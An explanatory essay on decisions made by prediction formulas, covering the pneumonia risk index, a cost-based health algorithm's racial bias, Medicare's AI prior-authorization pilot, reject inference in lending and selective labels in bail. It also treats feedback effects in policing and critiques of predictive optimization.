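The Pneumonia Severity Index helps doctors decide whether someone with pneumonia needs to be in hospital. The physician Michael Fine and colleagues built it from the records of 14,199 patients and published it in 1997. People aged 50 or younger with normal vital signs and no other serious illness go straight into the lowest risk class. Everyone else starts with one point for each year of age, minus ten for women. The doctor then adds points for other illnesses, physical signs and test results, such as 30 for cancer, 20 for confusion, 20 for very fast breathing and 10 for heart failure. A 62-year-old woman with heart failure and very fast breathing has 82 points, or 102 if she is also confused.

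To validate the rule, Fine and colleagues applied it to another 38,039 hospital patients:

| Class | Points | Share who died |
|---|---|---|
| I | not needed | 0.1% |
| II | 70 or fewer | 0.6% |
| III | 71–90 | 2.8% |
| IV | 91–130 | 8.2% |
| V | more than 130 | 29.2% |

Thomas Marrie and colleagues then tested the rule's effect on treatment in a trial at 19 Canadian hospitals, published in 2000. Hospitals chosen at random adopted a plan that advised doctors to treat patients at home if they scored 90 points or fewer. These hospitals admitted 31 percent of low-risk patients, compared with 49 percent at the other hospitals, and their patients did just as well. The plan also included a specific antibiotic and criteria for discharge, so the results can't be attributed to the score alone. Earlier studies had found that telling doctors a calculated probability, without other measures, did little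 to change their decisions. Child protection scores later had similarly little effect on caseworkers' decisions in Colorado.

Medicine suits the method because doctors and patients agree that the patient should survive, and because death is easy to record. A hospital can count deaths among the patients it sends home as well as those it admits, but it cannot observe how an admitted patient would have done at home. For example, a 25-year-old man with very fast breathing and dangerously low oxygen scores only 55 points on the index, since low oxygen adds just ten. He will probably live, but partly because hospitals give such patients oxygen, so a sensible doctor would admit him despite his low score.

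### When the target is cost

Many US hospitals and insurers run programs that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex health needs. Places are limited, so the hospitals and insurers use commercial formulas to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used formulas. It compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital with their medical records. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its program and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who could recommend them for it.

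Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Among patients the formula rated as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The formula predicted medical costs, and because Black patients had less access to care, their care cost about $1,800 less a year than that of equally ill white patients.

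Checking accuracy would not have exposed this problem, because the formula predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist regularly, and their care costs $10,000 a year. The other can't get time off work for appointments, and their care costs $6,000. A formula can predict both costs perfectly and still assign the extra nurse to the first person, who already gets more care.

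To estimate how many Black patients had missed out, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of the selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Changing what the formula predicted had a smaller effect than this widely quoted simulation. When the researchers built new formulas from the same data, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group if the formula predicted cost and 26.7 percent if it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The researchers also worked with the formula's maker on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same scores, by 84 percent.

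Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that the health system's real goal may have been to cut costs. If so, the target matched the goal, and the objection should be to the goal itself. People usually attribute the problem to a badly chosen proxy, assuming that the designers wanted to find the sickest patients and wrongly expected cost to identify them. Which explanation is right affects the remedy, since an organization will welcome a better target if it wants to help the sickest patients, but may not if it wants to save money.

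The maker's willingness to change the formula suggests that it, at least, had chosen a poor proxy. Its customers' motives are harder to know. But total cost was a questionable target even for a hospital that cared only about money, because the most expensive patients are not necessarily the ones extra help would benefit most. The same is true of New Zealand's benefit claimants.

### Hours of care in Arkansas

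Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes, pays for helpers to visit elderly and disabled people at home in Arkansas. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state began using a formula that sorted people into groups by their answers to a long assessment and gave everyone in a group the same number of hours. The groups came from research on how much care similar people used.

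Officials wanted people with the same needs to get the same help whichever nurse assessed them. This was a reasonable aim, given how much professionals disagree about identical cases. But many people lost hours of care although their health had not improved. The journalist Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. A lawsuit uncovered programming mistakes that had mostly reduced people's hours. One of them was in how the software handled cerebral palsy. The assessor who recorded no foot problems for an amputee was using this system.

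In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from applying the formula to the people who had sued. The next year a county judge barred its use altogether because the state had not properly told the public about the change before adopting it. That ruling did not establish how many hours anyone should have received. The state has since replaced the formula.

Records of past care could not have settled that question either, because how much help people used depended partly on how much the state had paid for and whether a relative could fill the gaps. A hospital can check a forecast of a pneumonia patient's risk of death against what happened, but there is no comparable record of how many hours of care someone who needs help getting out of bed should get.

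### nH Predict and the length of a stay

The insurer UnitedHealth is defending a lawsuit over nH Predict, a formula that forecasts how long patients will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The lawsuit concerns patients in UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. These plans pay for a nursing facility only while a patient needs skilled care there every day.

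The claimants allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage, although it had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide. They also allege that patients win more than nine in ten appeals but that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so even if these figures are correct, they do not show that nine in ten denials are wrong.

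*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the nH Predict formula and naviHealth, the company that runs the formula. This supports the claimants' suspicion, but it doesn't show how much of the increase the formula caused, because naviHealth's staff started reviewing UnitedHealth's cases at the same time.

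UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict formula decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage, but that only doctors can deny it, applying Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use its forecasts to prepare for a patient's return home, for example by arranging care or ordering safety equipment. The company adds that Congress expected Medicare Advantage plans to control costs by checking whether care is necessary, and that paying for useless care leaves less for everyone else because members' plans draw on shared funds.

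However, UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a stay should continue. A patient with a short forecast may therefore be reviewed earlier, and so could be denied coverage earlier, even if a doctor makes the decision independently and the forecast is never given as the reason.

A forecast is also a poor limit on a stay. If nH Predict gave the median stay for similar patients, about half of them would stay longer than forecast. This would matter little to a coordinator arranging for a wheelchair, who can change the delivery date, but a great deal if staff treated the forecast as the day payment should stop.

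In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract to continue. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents showing how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, but not the formula's data or source code. *Plaintiffs’ Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that by August the parties were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a late defense to the claim that members had overpaid for their plans. The court had not yet decided whether the formula had replaced doctors' decisions.

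### Medicare copies private insurers

Doctors rarely needed advance approval for treatment in traditional Medicare until January 2026, when the government started a pilot called WISeR in six states. It covers 41 types of service that officials consider vulnerable to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private contractors use AI to help review doctors' requests. Doctors can skip the request, but a contractor may then review the claim before Medicare pays.

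The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, justified it partly by what private insurers already do. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) notes that people in Medicare Advantage receive 9.2 percent fewer low-value services than people in traditional Medicare, and that 92 percent of insurers in one survey used AI or planned to use or explore it. This is a precedent for reviewing claims but not necessarily for actuarial judgment, because the contractors check requests against Medicare's coverage rules and do not have to predict how a patient will do.

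CMS pays the contractors a share of the money that Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. Suppose a procedure costs $5,000, Medicare used to refuse 3 percent of such claims anyway, and the contractor's share is 10 percent. A denial that stands then earns

5,000 × 0.97 × 0.10 = $485

while an approval earns nothing. If the doctor later wins approval or an appeal, the contractor loses the payment. But even a denial with only an even chance of surviving is worth about $240 on average, so a contractor can profit from doubtful ones.

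CMS tried to limit this incentive. A human clinician must review every denial, doctors can resubmit requests as often as they like, and contractors earn less if audits find poor decisions. The financial penalty looks weak. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for its records, low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent. In the example, a 10 percent cut would still leave $436 for each denial that stood.

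*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and reports of patient harm in records EFF obtained. Two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them denied more than it approved. A report from Senator Cantwell's office found that decisions for patients in the University of Washington's medical system took 15 to 20 days, up from one to three days before the pilot.

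The contractors blamed many of the problems on a rushed start. Hanson notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS's warning letters to four contractors do not prove that anyone lost necessary care. CMS can also point to an earlier rule requiring advance approval of routine ambulance trips. The rule cut spending without an increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

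The best evidence so far on WISeR's effects is a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, which compared the six states with the rest of the country. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that in the first six months, patients received 15 percent fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20 percent fewer of the other targeted services. The gap narrowed after the first three months. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) adds that use of other services did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop. It also notes that the data included people outside Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

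Neprash said that the researchers could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Fewer injections would save money in either case. To find out, someone would have to follow the patients who went without treatment and measure their pain, movement and need for other care. CMS plans to monitor outcomes such as hospital stays and new prescriptions for pain medicine, but it starts from the savings when it calculates what to pay contractors.

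The pilot's future is uncertain. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice creating WISeR to Congress (*Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026). In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a proposal to repeal the notice. A House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but Congress passed a temporary spending law that kept the pilot going until December 11, 2026.

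### Who must decide a denial

Several states now require a clinician to make the decision when an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. California's law took effect in January 2025. Texas has restricted automated denials since September 2025, and Arizona has required a medical director to review them since mid-2026. Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* also lists Washington among the states where AI alone cannot refuse care on these grounds. Arizona, Texas and Washington are all in Medicare's WISeR pilot, but state insurance laws generally do not govern traditional Medicare because it is a federal program.

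CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, set a similar limit for Medicare Advantage plans in February 2024. It told them they could use software to help predict how long a patient would need care, but could not end coverage based on that prediction alone.

These rules specify who must make the decision, but a clinician can approve a computer's recommendation without examining the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system was meant to speed up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and that its reviews took place after treatment, so they did not stop patients from getting care. UnitedHealth says its doctors already make every denial. If so, a rule requiring a doctor's decision would change little there, and coordinators could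 keep using the forecast to schedule reviews.

An insurer might still defend a denial by citing medicine's success with prediction rules. Suppose it refused to pay for hospital care for anyone with 90 points or fewer on the pneumonia index, and cited the Canadian trial as support. The index would predict death as accurately as before. But doctors in that trial could admit a low-scoring patient whenever they saw a reason to, and they admitted 31 percent of low-scoring patients. The insurer would refuse to pay for all of those admissions, including that of the young man who needs oxygen. The trial supports using the score to advise a doctor who wants the patient to recover, but not letting a payer use it to overrule that doctor.

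## How errors come to light, and when they do not

An insurer that charges too little finds out when claims exceed premiums. It covers everyone who buys at its prices, so it learns the outcomes of both its safe and its risky customers. Most of the decisions that officials have handed to formulas produce selective labels, meaning that the decision prevents officials from seeing some of the outcomes that would help show whether it was right.

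| Decision | Mistake that shows | Mistake that stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | A borrower defaults | A refused applicant would have repaid |
| Bail or parole | A released person offends | A detained person would not have offended |
| Child protection | A child left at home is hurt | A child in foster care would have been safe at home |
| Benefit fraud checks | A checked claim turns out to be honest | An unchecked claim is fraudulent |

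In every row but the last, the hidden mistake harms the person the decision maker treated as a risk. Officials who answer only for visible mistakes therefore have a reason to refuse or detain too many people. Albright (2024) found signs of this among bail judges, who received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 50 percent in borderline cases. Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a released defendant was later arrested for violence.

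### The applicants a lender refuses

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. The lender accepts 600, and 5 percent of them, or 30 people, default. If 10 percent of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, the default rate for all applicants is 7 percent. If half of the refused applicants would have defaulted, it is 23 percent. The lender's records are identical in both cases, so the lender can tell only that the overall rate lies between 3 percent, if every refused applicant would have repaid, and 43 percent, if none would have.

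Real portfolios have gaps of this size. *An Empirical Survey of Reject Inference Techniques* (Gregory and Etimova, 2013) describes about 100,000 credit card applications, of which lenders refused 55 percent. Among the accepted customers, 4.8 percent went bad. Since no one knows how many of the refused applicants would have gone bad, the rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 2 to 57 percent.

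Lenders try to fill the gap with reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have repaid. One method, extrapolation, uses a formula built on accepted applicants to label the refused ones as good or bad, then builds a new formula from both groups. Another, reweighting, gives some accepted applicants more weight. If a lender accepted 50 people in a score band and refused 150, each of the 50 counts four times. Both methods usually assume that refused applicants would have behaved like accepted ones with the same recorded traits. This assumption fails if a loan officer turned people down for a good reason that was not recorded.

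*AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of lending to small Malaysian businesses, applied a formula built on approved applicants to 264 rejected ones. None scored as low-risk, but this shows only that the formula agreed with the lender, because nobody knew whether any of the 264 would have repaid. *AI-BAAM* took the result as a sign that the rejections had been sound and that the formula would work for new kinds of applicant.

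Gregory and Etimova describe a better source, the accounts that refused applicants opened with other lenders. The statisticians David Hand and William Henley addressed the problem in a 1993 paper, *Can reject inference ever work?* According to *Solving sample selection bias in credit scoring*, they thought the only robust method was to lend to some of the people a lender would normally refuse and see what happens.

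A few lenders have given credit to applicants they would normally refuse. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) used the records of one that, in 1997, accepted nearly everyone who applied and noted whom it would normally have refused. A formula built only on the people it would normally have accepted correctly classified 76.2 percent of such people, but only 70.8 percent of all applicants. A formula built on all applicants correctly classified 72.2 percent of them. Leaving out the refused applicants therefore made the formula only slightly less accurate, but made it look more than five percentage points more accurate than it was. Reweighting the accepted applicants to represent all applicants barely helped.

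Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, reached a similar conclusion with data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66 percent went at least three months overdue, compared with 39 percent of the loans it approved in the normal way. The best method of reject inference raised the formula's AUC on the random sample from 0.80 to 0.82. Counting every refused applicant as a defaulter lowered it to 0.67.

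Kozodoi and colleagues got more benefit from measuring the formula's accuracy properly. They assigned each refused applicant an imaginary outcome at random, using odds from an earlier score, and then calculated the formula's accuracy. They repeated this many times and averaged the results, which cut the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. They calculated that a lender who used the method to decide how many applicants to accept could raise its profit by about 8 percent. They could check these results only because Monedo had made the random loans.

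These findings also bear on the evidence that formulas predict well. Many tests of parole and bail formulas, like the Pennsylvania parole study, cover only people whom officials released, so a formula's accuracy in those tests may differ from its accuracy among everyone it scores.

### Why courts can seldom run the same test

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) treats bail and bank lending as examples of the same statistical problem, but the remedies available to a bank and a court are very different. Monedo paid for its information with its own money, whereas a court that released a random sample of the defendants it considered dangerous would risk strangers' safety. A court also has no equivalent of another lender's records, because nobody else can release someone the court has detained.

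Banks, too, have supervisors who expect them to look for mistakes. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter from a 2007 manual for US bank examiners, tells them to check whether managers compare a formula's forecasts with actual results and track the cases in which staff overrule it. It also describes how a bank can try a new strategy on some of its accounts while keeping the old one for the rest. A bank has its own reason to check its formulas, since one that underestimates risk leaves it with bad loans.

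Courts sometimes get the missing evidence from a change of policy. Kentucky, for example, introduced a program that released all defendants who met certain conditions. The program reveals how those defendants behave when free, but not how defendants outside it would behave if released.

### Lenient and strict judges in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a way around part of the problem. They used the records of about 758,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained a machine-learning model on the defendants whom judges had released. The model mainly predicted failure to appear in court, the risk that judges had to consider under New York law. The study refers to failure to appear as "crime".

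The method relies on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and 18 of them fail to appear, while a strict judge releases 80 and 15 fail to appear. The researchers can use the model to select ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail as well. If six of those ten had failed to appear, 12 failures remain among the other 80, so the model does better than the strict judge while jailing the same number of people. The researchers don't have to guess what jailed defendants would have done, because the outcomes for all 90 are on record.

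This comparison can test jailing more people than the lenient judge did, but not releasing someone whom that judge jailed. It also assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at noticing warning signs missing from the records. If they are better, the comparison attributes their skill to the model.

The gains mentioned earlier, of up to 24.7 percent less crime or 41.9 percent less jailing, come from a simulation in which the model could also release people whom judges had jailed. The researchers also had to assume that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, much as a lender does in reject inference. If judges jailed some of these people for good reasons that the records omit, such as threats made in the courtroom, the gains would be smaller.

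A judge may also care about more than the outcome an algorithm predicts, such as violence or racial inequality. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this in their simulations and found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that racial disparities could shrink at the same time. Later work on New York supports a more modest version of their case against the judges. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports the economist Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20 percent of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

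Some researchers now prefer to give a range rather than fill in the missing outcomes. In the example, 18 of the lenient judge's 90 released defendants failed to appear, and nobody knows how many of the ten detained defendants would have done the same. If the judge had released all 100, between 18 and 28 would have failed to appear. The strict judge's records give a much wider range, from 15 to 35, so the most lenient judges' records are the most informative. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) develops this reasoning and applies it to releasing every defendant in a New York sample. A similar calculation for each race helps show whether judges treat equally risky Black and white defendants alike.

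*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that if judges act on facts missing from the records, researchers can estimate only a range for how much better or worse an algorithm would do. They can get a single estimate by assuming that released and jailed defendants with the same records carry the same risk, but that assumption is the point in dispute.

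### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Decisions based on a forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a court starts sending defendants text messages about their hearings, and more of them turn up. A formula built on older records will then overstate the risk of missed hearings. In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) call forecasts that persist after the conditions behind them have changed "zombie predictions".

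A decision can also help make a bad forecast come true. *Compounding Injustice* (Laufer 2019), an undergraduate thesis based on Philadelphia court records, found evidence that imprisonment increased people's later convictions, even after accounting for recorded risk factors. If so, a high score that sends someone to prison raises that person's risk, and their next score will be higher. But, as with the bail evidence, judges may have imprisoned people who were more dangerous in ways the records do not show, which could also explain their later convictions.

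Retraining a formula on new data may not correct it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyzes a decision maker whose formula both changes people's behavior and determines whose outcomes are recorded. In one example, the decision maker learns only from the people it accepts. The error rate it sees keeps falling as the formula moves toward one extreme, so retraining moves the formula all the way to that extreme.

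Police records are especially prone to this problem because arrests depend on where officers look. Suppose 6 percent of the drivers in one group carry drugs and 4 percent in another. If police search 500 drivers from each, they make 30 arrests in the first group and 20 in the second, so the first accounts for 60 percent of arrests. If they then devote 60 percent of their next 1,000 searches to the first group, its share of arrests rises to 69 percent. If they match searches to arrests again, it rises to 77 percent, although the drivers' behavior has not changed.

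The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt calls this the ratchet effect. Reviewing his book in *History, Race, and Prediction*, Gross (2008) thinks the clearest cases involve race because the association of Black people with crime is much older than the statistics. Yoram Margalioth replies to Harcourt in *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective*, objecting that the ratchet requires police to make an obvious mistake. In the example, the share of searches that find drugs stays at 6 and 4 percent throughout, and officers who looked at those rates would see that nothing had changed. He also objects that the argument assumes searches deter nobody. Both objections are sound, but a formula trained on arrest counts would make the same mistake unless its designers corrected for the number of searches.

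Insurers mostly avoid this problem because policyholders report their own losses. A householder whose home burns down files a claim whether or not the insurer was monitoring the property.

### When targeting raises crime

Harcourt's other argument, in *Against Prediction* (2007), allows for deterrence. Harcourt contends that concentrating on a high-risk group can increase total crime, depending on each group's elasticity, meaning how strongly its offending responds to policing. If police search one group more, they have to search everyone else less. The targeted group may offend a little less, while the others notice that they are unlikely to be caught and offend more. Gross explains that people with few lawful ways to earn money may be slow to give up crime, so the group with the higher crime rate could easily be the less responsive one.

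For example, suppose there are 2,000 drivers in group A and 8,000 in group B, and police can make 1,000 searches. At first they search 10 percent of each group. They then move 400 searches from B to A, so that they search 30 percent of A and 5 percent of B. The table shows two possible results:

| Policy and response | Offenders in A | Offenders in B | Total | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal search rates | 160 | 400 | 560 | 56 |
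| Targeting A, which responds weakly | 140 | 480 | 620 | 66 |
| Targeting A, which responds strongly | 60 | 440 | 500 | 40 |

Police catch more offenders but crime rises when A responds weakly, while they catch fewer and crime falls when A responds strongly. The number of successful searches, which police can easily count, is therefore misleading in both cases. The statistician Cosma Shalizi notes in his review that the relative size of the groups also matters, since a small increase in crime in a large group can outweigh a big drop in a small one.

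The example proves only that targeting can backfire. Harcourt's claim is also conditional, and whether real groups respond this way is an empirical question. The sociologist Peter Moskos finds the argument intriguing, but "more as theory than as practice". Margalioth maintains that profiling is efficient if police do it properly, which would mean searching where one more search prevents the most crime rather than where it finds the most offenders. But this requires knowing how each group responds, which arrest records do not show.

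Harcourt's *Against Prediction* recommends that police choose whom to search at random, because otherwise profiling distorts their measurements of how often different groups offend. Random searches are the police counterpart of Monedo's random loans. They are easier to justify than releasing defendants at random, though they still mean stopping people whom nobody suspects.

### Checking tools already in use

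Raji and colleagues argue that agencies should test whether a tool improves decisions and outcomes, as well as whether its forecasts are accurate. A tool can fail either test. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospitals that a patient may have a life-threatening reaction to infection, had a reported AUC above 0.80. When outside researchers checked it on thousands of patients with sepsis, it missed 67 percent of them, and it raised so many false alarms that staff began to distrust it. The researchers could find these errors because hospitals record who develops sepsis whether or not the model gives a warning.

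Testing a tool's effect requires comparing cases decided with it and cases decided without it. An agency can compare results before and after introducing a score or, better, show the score in a random selection of cases, as the Wisconsin bail trial did. Randomizing the score is much easier to defend than randomizing release, because a judge still decides every case. Such a trial can show whether the score changes decisions and recorded offenses, but it cannot show what each detained person would have done if released.

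Even extensive documentation of a tool may omit the facts needed to find errors. Raji and colleagues give the example of New York City, which publishes extensive information about the accuracy of its pretrial risk assessment but not about how judges' release decisions change with the score. Other research follows what happens to defendants after judges release or detain them, but lacks their scores. To connect the two, the city would have to record the score, the judge's decision and the later outcome for each case in one place.

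## Why a price needs only a forecast and a penalty needs more

An insurer needs little more than a forecast of the loss to price fire cover for a house, because the premium hardly affects whether the house burns down. A court that jails a defendant, or an agency that puts a child in foster care, is trying to change what happens next, so it also needs to know what effect its decision will have. It should be surer of the forecast before it acts, because people can lose their liberty or their family if it is wrong.

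### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some public decisions may need only a forecast too. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compared two people. One faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, so she needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. The other sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. He only needs to know how likely rain is, because an umbrella keeps him dry without affecting the weather.

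If *X* is the decision, *Y* the outcome (here, rain) and π the payoff, the effect of changing the decision is

dπ/d*X* = ∂π/∂*X* + (∂π/∂*Y*) × (∂*Y*/∂*X*)

The first term is the direct benefit of the decision, which depends on how much it rains, so estimating it requires a forecast. The second is the benefit of changing the outcome, and estimating it requires knowing how the decision affects that outcome. The second term is zero for the umbrella, and the first is zero for the rain dance. Kleinberg and his co-authors call decisions like the umbrella one "prediction policy problems" and include bail and lending among them.

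A fire premium can be set largely from a forecast because the premium has little effect on whether a fire occurs. In some insurance and credit decisions, however, the price affects the outcome. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) points out that a higher interest rate can make a borrower more likely to default, and a higher life insurance premium can make a customer more likely to stop paying and lose the cover.

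The main example in *Prediction Policy Problems* is hip and knee replacement. About 500,000 Medicare patients a year have the surgery, at roughly $15,000 each. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little good for someone who dies soon afterward. The researchers trained a model on the records of 65,395 patients and tested it on 32,695 others. Among the tenth it rated riskiest, 24 percent died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with about 4 percent of all patients. Giving the riskiest tenth's operations to eligible people at ordinary risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, or nearly four for each futile operation avoided.

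Wang and colleagues object that the model predicts who will die rather than who will benefit. Some patients might gladly take the risk for a chance of walking without pain, and allocating surgery by formula would take that choice away from them. Kleinberg and colleagues had checked part of this and found that signs of need, such as doctor visits for joint pain, did not vary significantly with predicted risk of death. The riskiest patients therefore seemed to need surgery about as much as the others, which is a better reason to tell them and their surgeons about the forecast than to turn them away.

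### The riskiest person and the person a decision would help

*Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2018) argues that debates about the accuracy and bias of criminal risk scores overlook what the scores are for. A score that treats risk as fixed can give a judge a reason not to release someone, but little idea of what would make release safer.

Traits that predict rearrest need not cause it. For example, intensive policing of a neighborhood may lead to both more arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment would then predict rearrest, but a program that reduced resentment would not reduce arrests. An insurer can ignore this distinction. If owners of red sports cars crash more often, it can charge them more even if repainting the cars would not prevent accidents.

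As with New Zealand's benefit claimants, the people at highest risk may not be those a measure would help most. Suppose a court can offer defendants a free ride to their hearings. Most people in group A intend to miss their hearings, and most people in group B have no car. The table shows what happens to 100 defendants from each group.

| Group | Miss a hearing without help | Miss a hearing if offered a ride | Missed hearings a ride prevents | Missed hearings jail prevents |
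|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| B | 25 | 10 | 15 | 25 |

A risk score ranks group A first. That is the right order for jailing people to prevent missed hearings, but the wrong order for offering rides. Raji and colleagues explain the difference using *Y*(0), a person's outcome without the measure, and *Y*(1), the outcome with it. A risk score estimates the expected value of *Y*(0), while the benefit depends on the difference between *Y*(1) and *Y*(0). Jail makes *Y*(1) almost zero, so ranking people by risk gives the same order as ranking them by benefit.

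This gives defenders of bail scores a good reply to Barabas and her co-authors. Nobody needs a theory of crime to know that a jailed defendant will not skip a hearing, so in the short run detention resembles an umbrella. But the resemblance ends when the person is released. Barabas and colleagues cite evidence that high bail, which often leads to detention, increases later offending, and Laufer found signs of a similar effect from imprisonment in Philadelphia. A court that looks only at the months before trial would miss this increase in offending.

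A forecast by itself is also most useful for the harshest measure. A court can use old records of who missed hearings to choose whom to jail, but it has to offer rides and see who turns up before it can choose whom to drive to court. Barabas and her co-authors want researchers to use machine learning to find possible causes of crime, then test remedies in randomized trials, as drug companies must. They report that only 16 percent of the interventions in a large survey of US criminal justice evaluations had been tested that way. More trials would help, but judges have to decide today's cases, and a forecast is the best evidence available for some of those decisions.

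Even if an agency knows whom it can help most, it might reasonably put the worst-off first, though this would do less good on average. Many US homelessness services rank people with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which Raji and her co-authors describe as measuring the chance that someone will be homeless again within two years without extra housing support. A formula cannot settle whether the worst-off or those most likely to benefit should come first, and adopting one can hide the fact that the agency has made that choice.

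Other public decisions are closer to deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Checking a benefit claim does not change whether the claim was correct, so an agency can sensibly check the claims most likely to contain errors, provided the checks do not change how other people behave. Choosing which restaurants to inspect is similar. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) estimated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education by dividing each algorithm's benefits by its net cost to the government. The return was infinite in every area, meaning that the algorithms had benefits and no net cost to the government. They took this as a reason for more research and careful evaluation, and not necessarily for using these particular algorithms more widely.

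### Eight systems and seven flaws

*Against Predictive Optimization* makes the broadest case against deciding by forecast. Its four authors, who include Barocas and Narayanan, searched 387 articles, reports and web pages for systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them. They found 47 possible uses and studied eight closely:

| System | What it predicts | What the user decides |
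|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Rearrest or a missed court date | Release before trial, or the amount of bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Foster care or repeated reports | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue | Success in a job | Whom to interview or hire |
| EAB Navigate | Dropping out of college | Which students to help |
| Upstart | Loan repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
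| Facebook's suicide tool | High risk of suicide | Whether to request a welfare check |
| Optum ImpactPro | Healthcare costs | Who gets extra care |
| Velogica | Death or a lapsed policy | Whether to offer life insurance, and at what rate |

Wang and colleagues looked for seven flaws in each system:

- A good forecast may not lead to a good decision.
- The target may differ from what people care about.
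- The training data may describe different people from those the system judges.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict.
- Accuracy can differ between groups in ways that better software cannot fix.
- A proper appeals process uses up the savings from automation.
- People learn to game the formula.

One of these flaws is that people can game a score. COMPAS's questionnaire asks defendants whether they agree that a hungry person has a right to steal, and they can easily guess which answer is better for them. A proposed US score for allocating kidneys would have favored patients expected to gain the most years of life from a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of getting one, which would have weakened patients' incentive to look after their kidneys. This was one reason the proposal was rejected.

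The researchers found some evidence of every flaw in every system, so they want people to presume that such systems are illegitimate until the developers show otherwise. But they rated their evidence as partial or circumstantial for 34 of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, including all seven for life insurance. They attribute this mainly to secretive companies and a lack of research. They may be right, but the case against insurers is still weaker than the case against COMPAS. Several of the flaws also affect human officials, who may misjudge unfamiliar people and seldom learn how a detained defendant would have behaved. Showing that a formula has these flaws therefore doesn't show that it is worse than the official it would replace.

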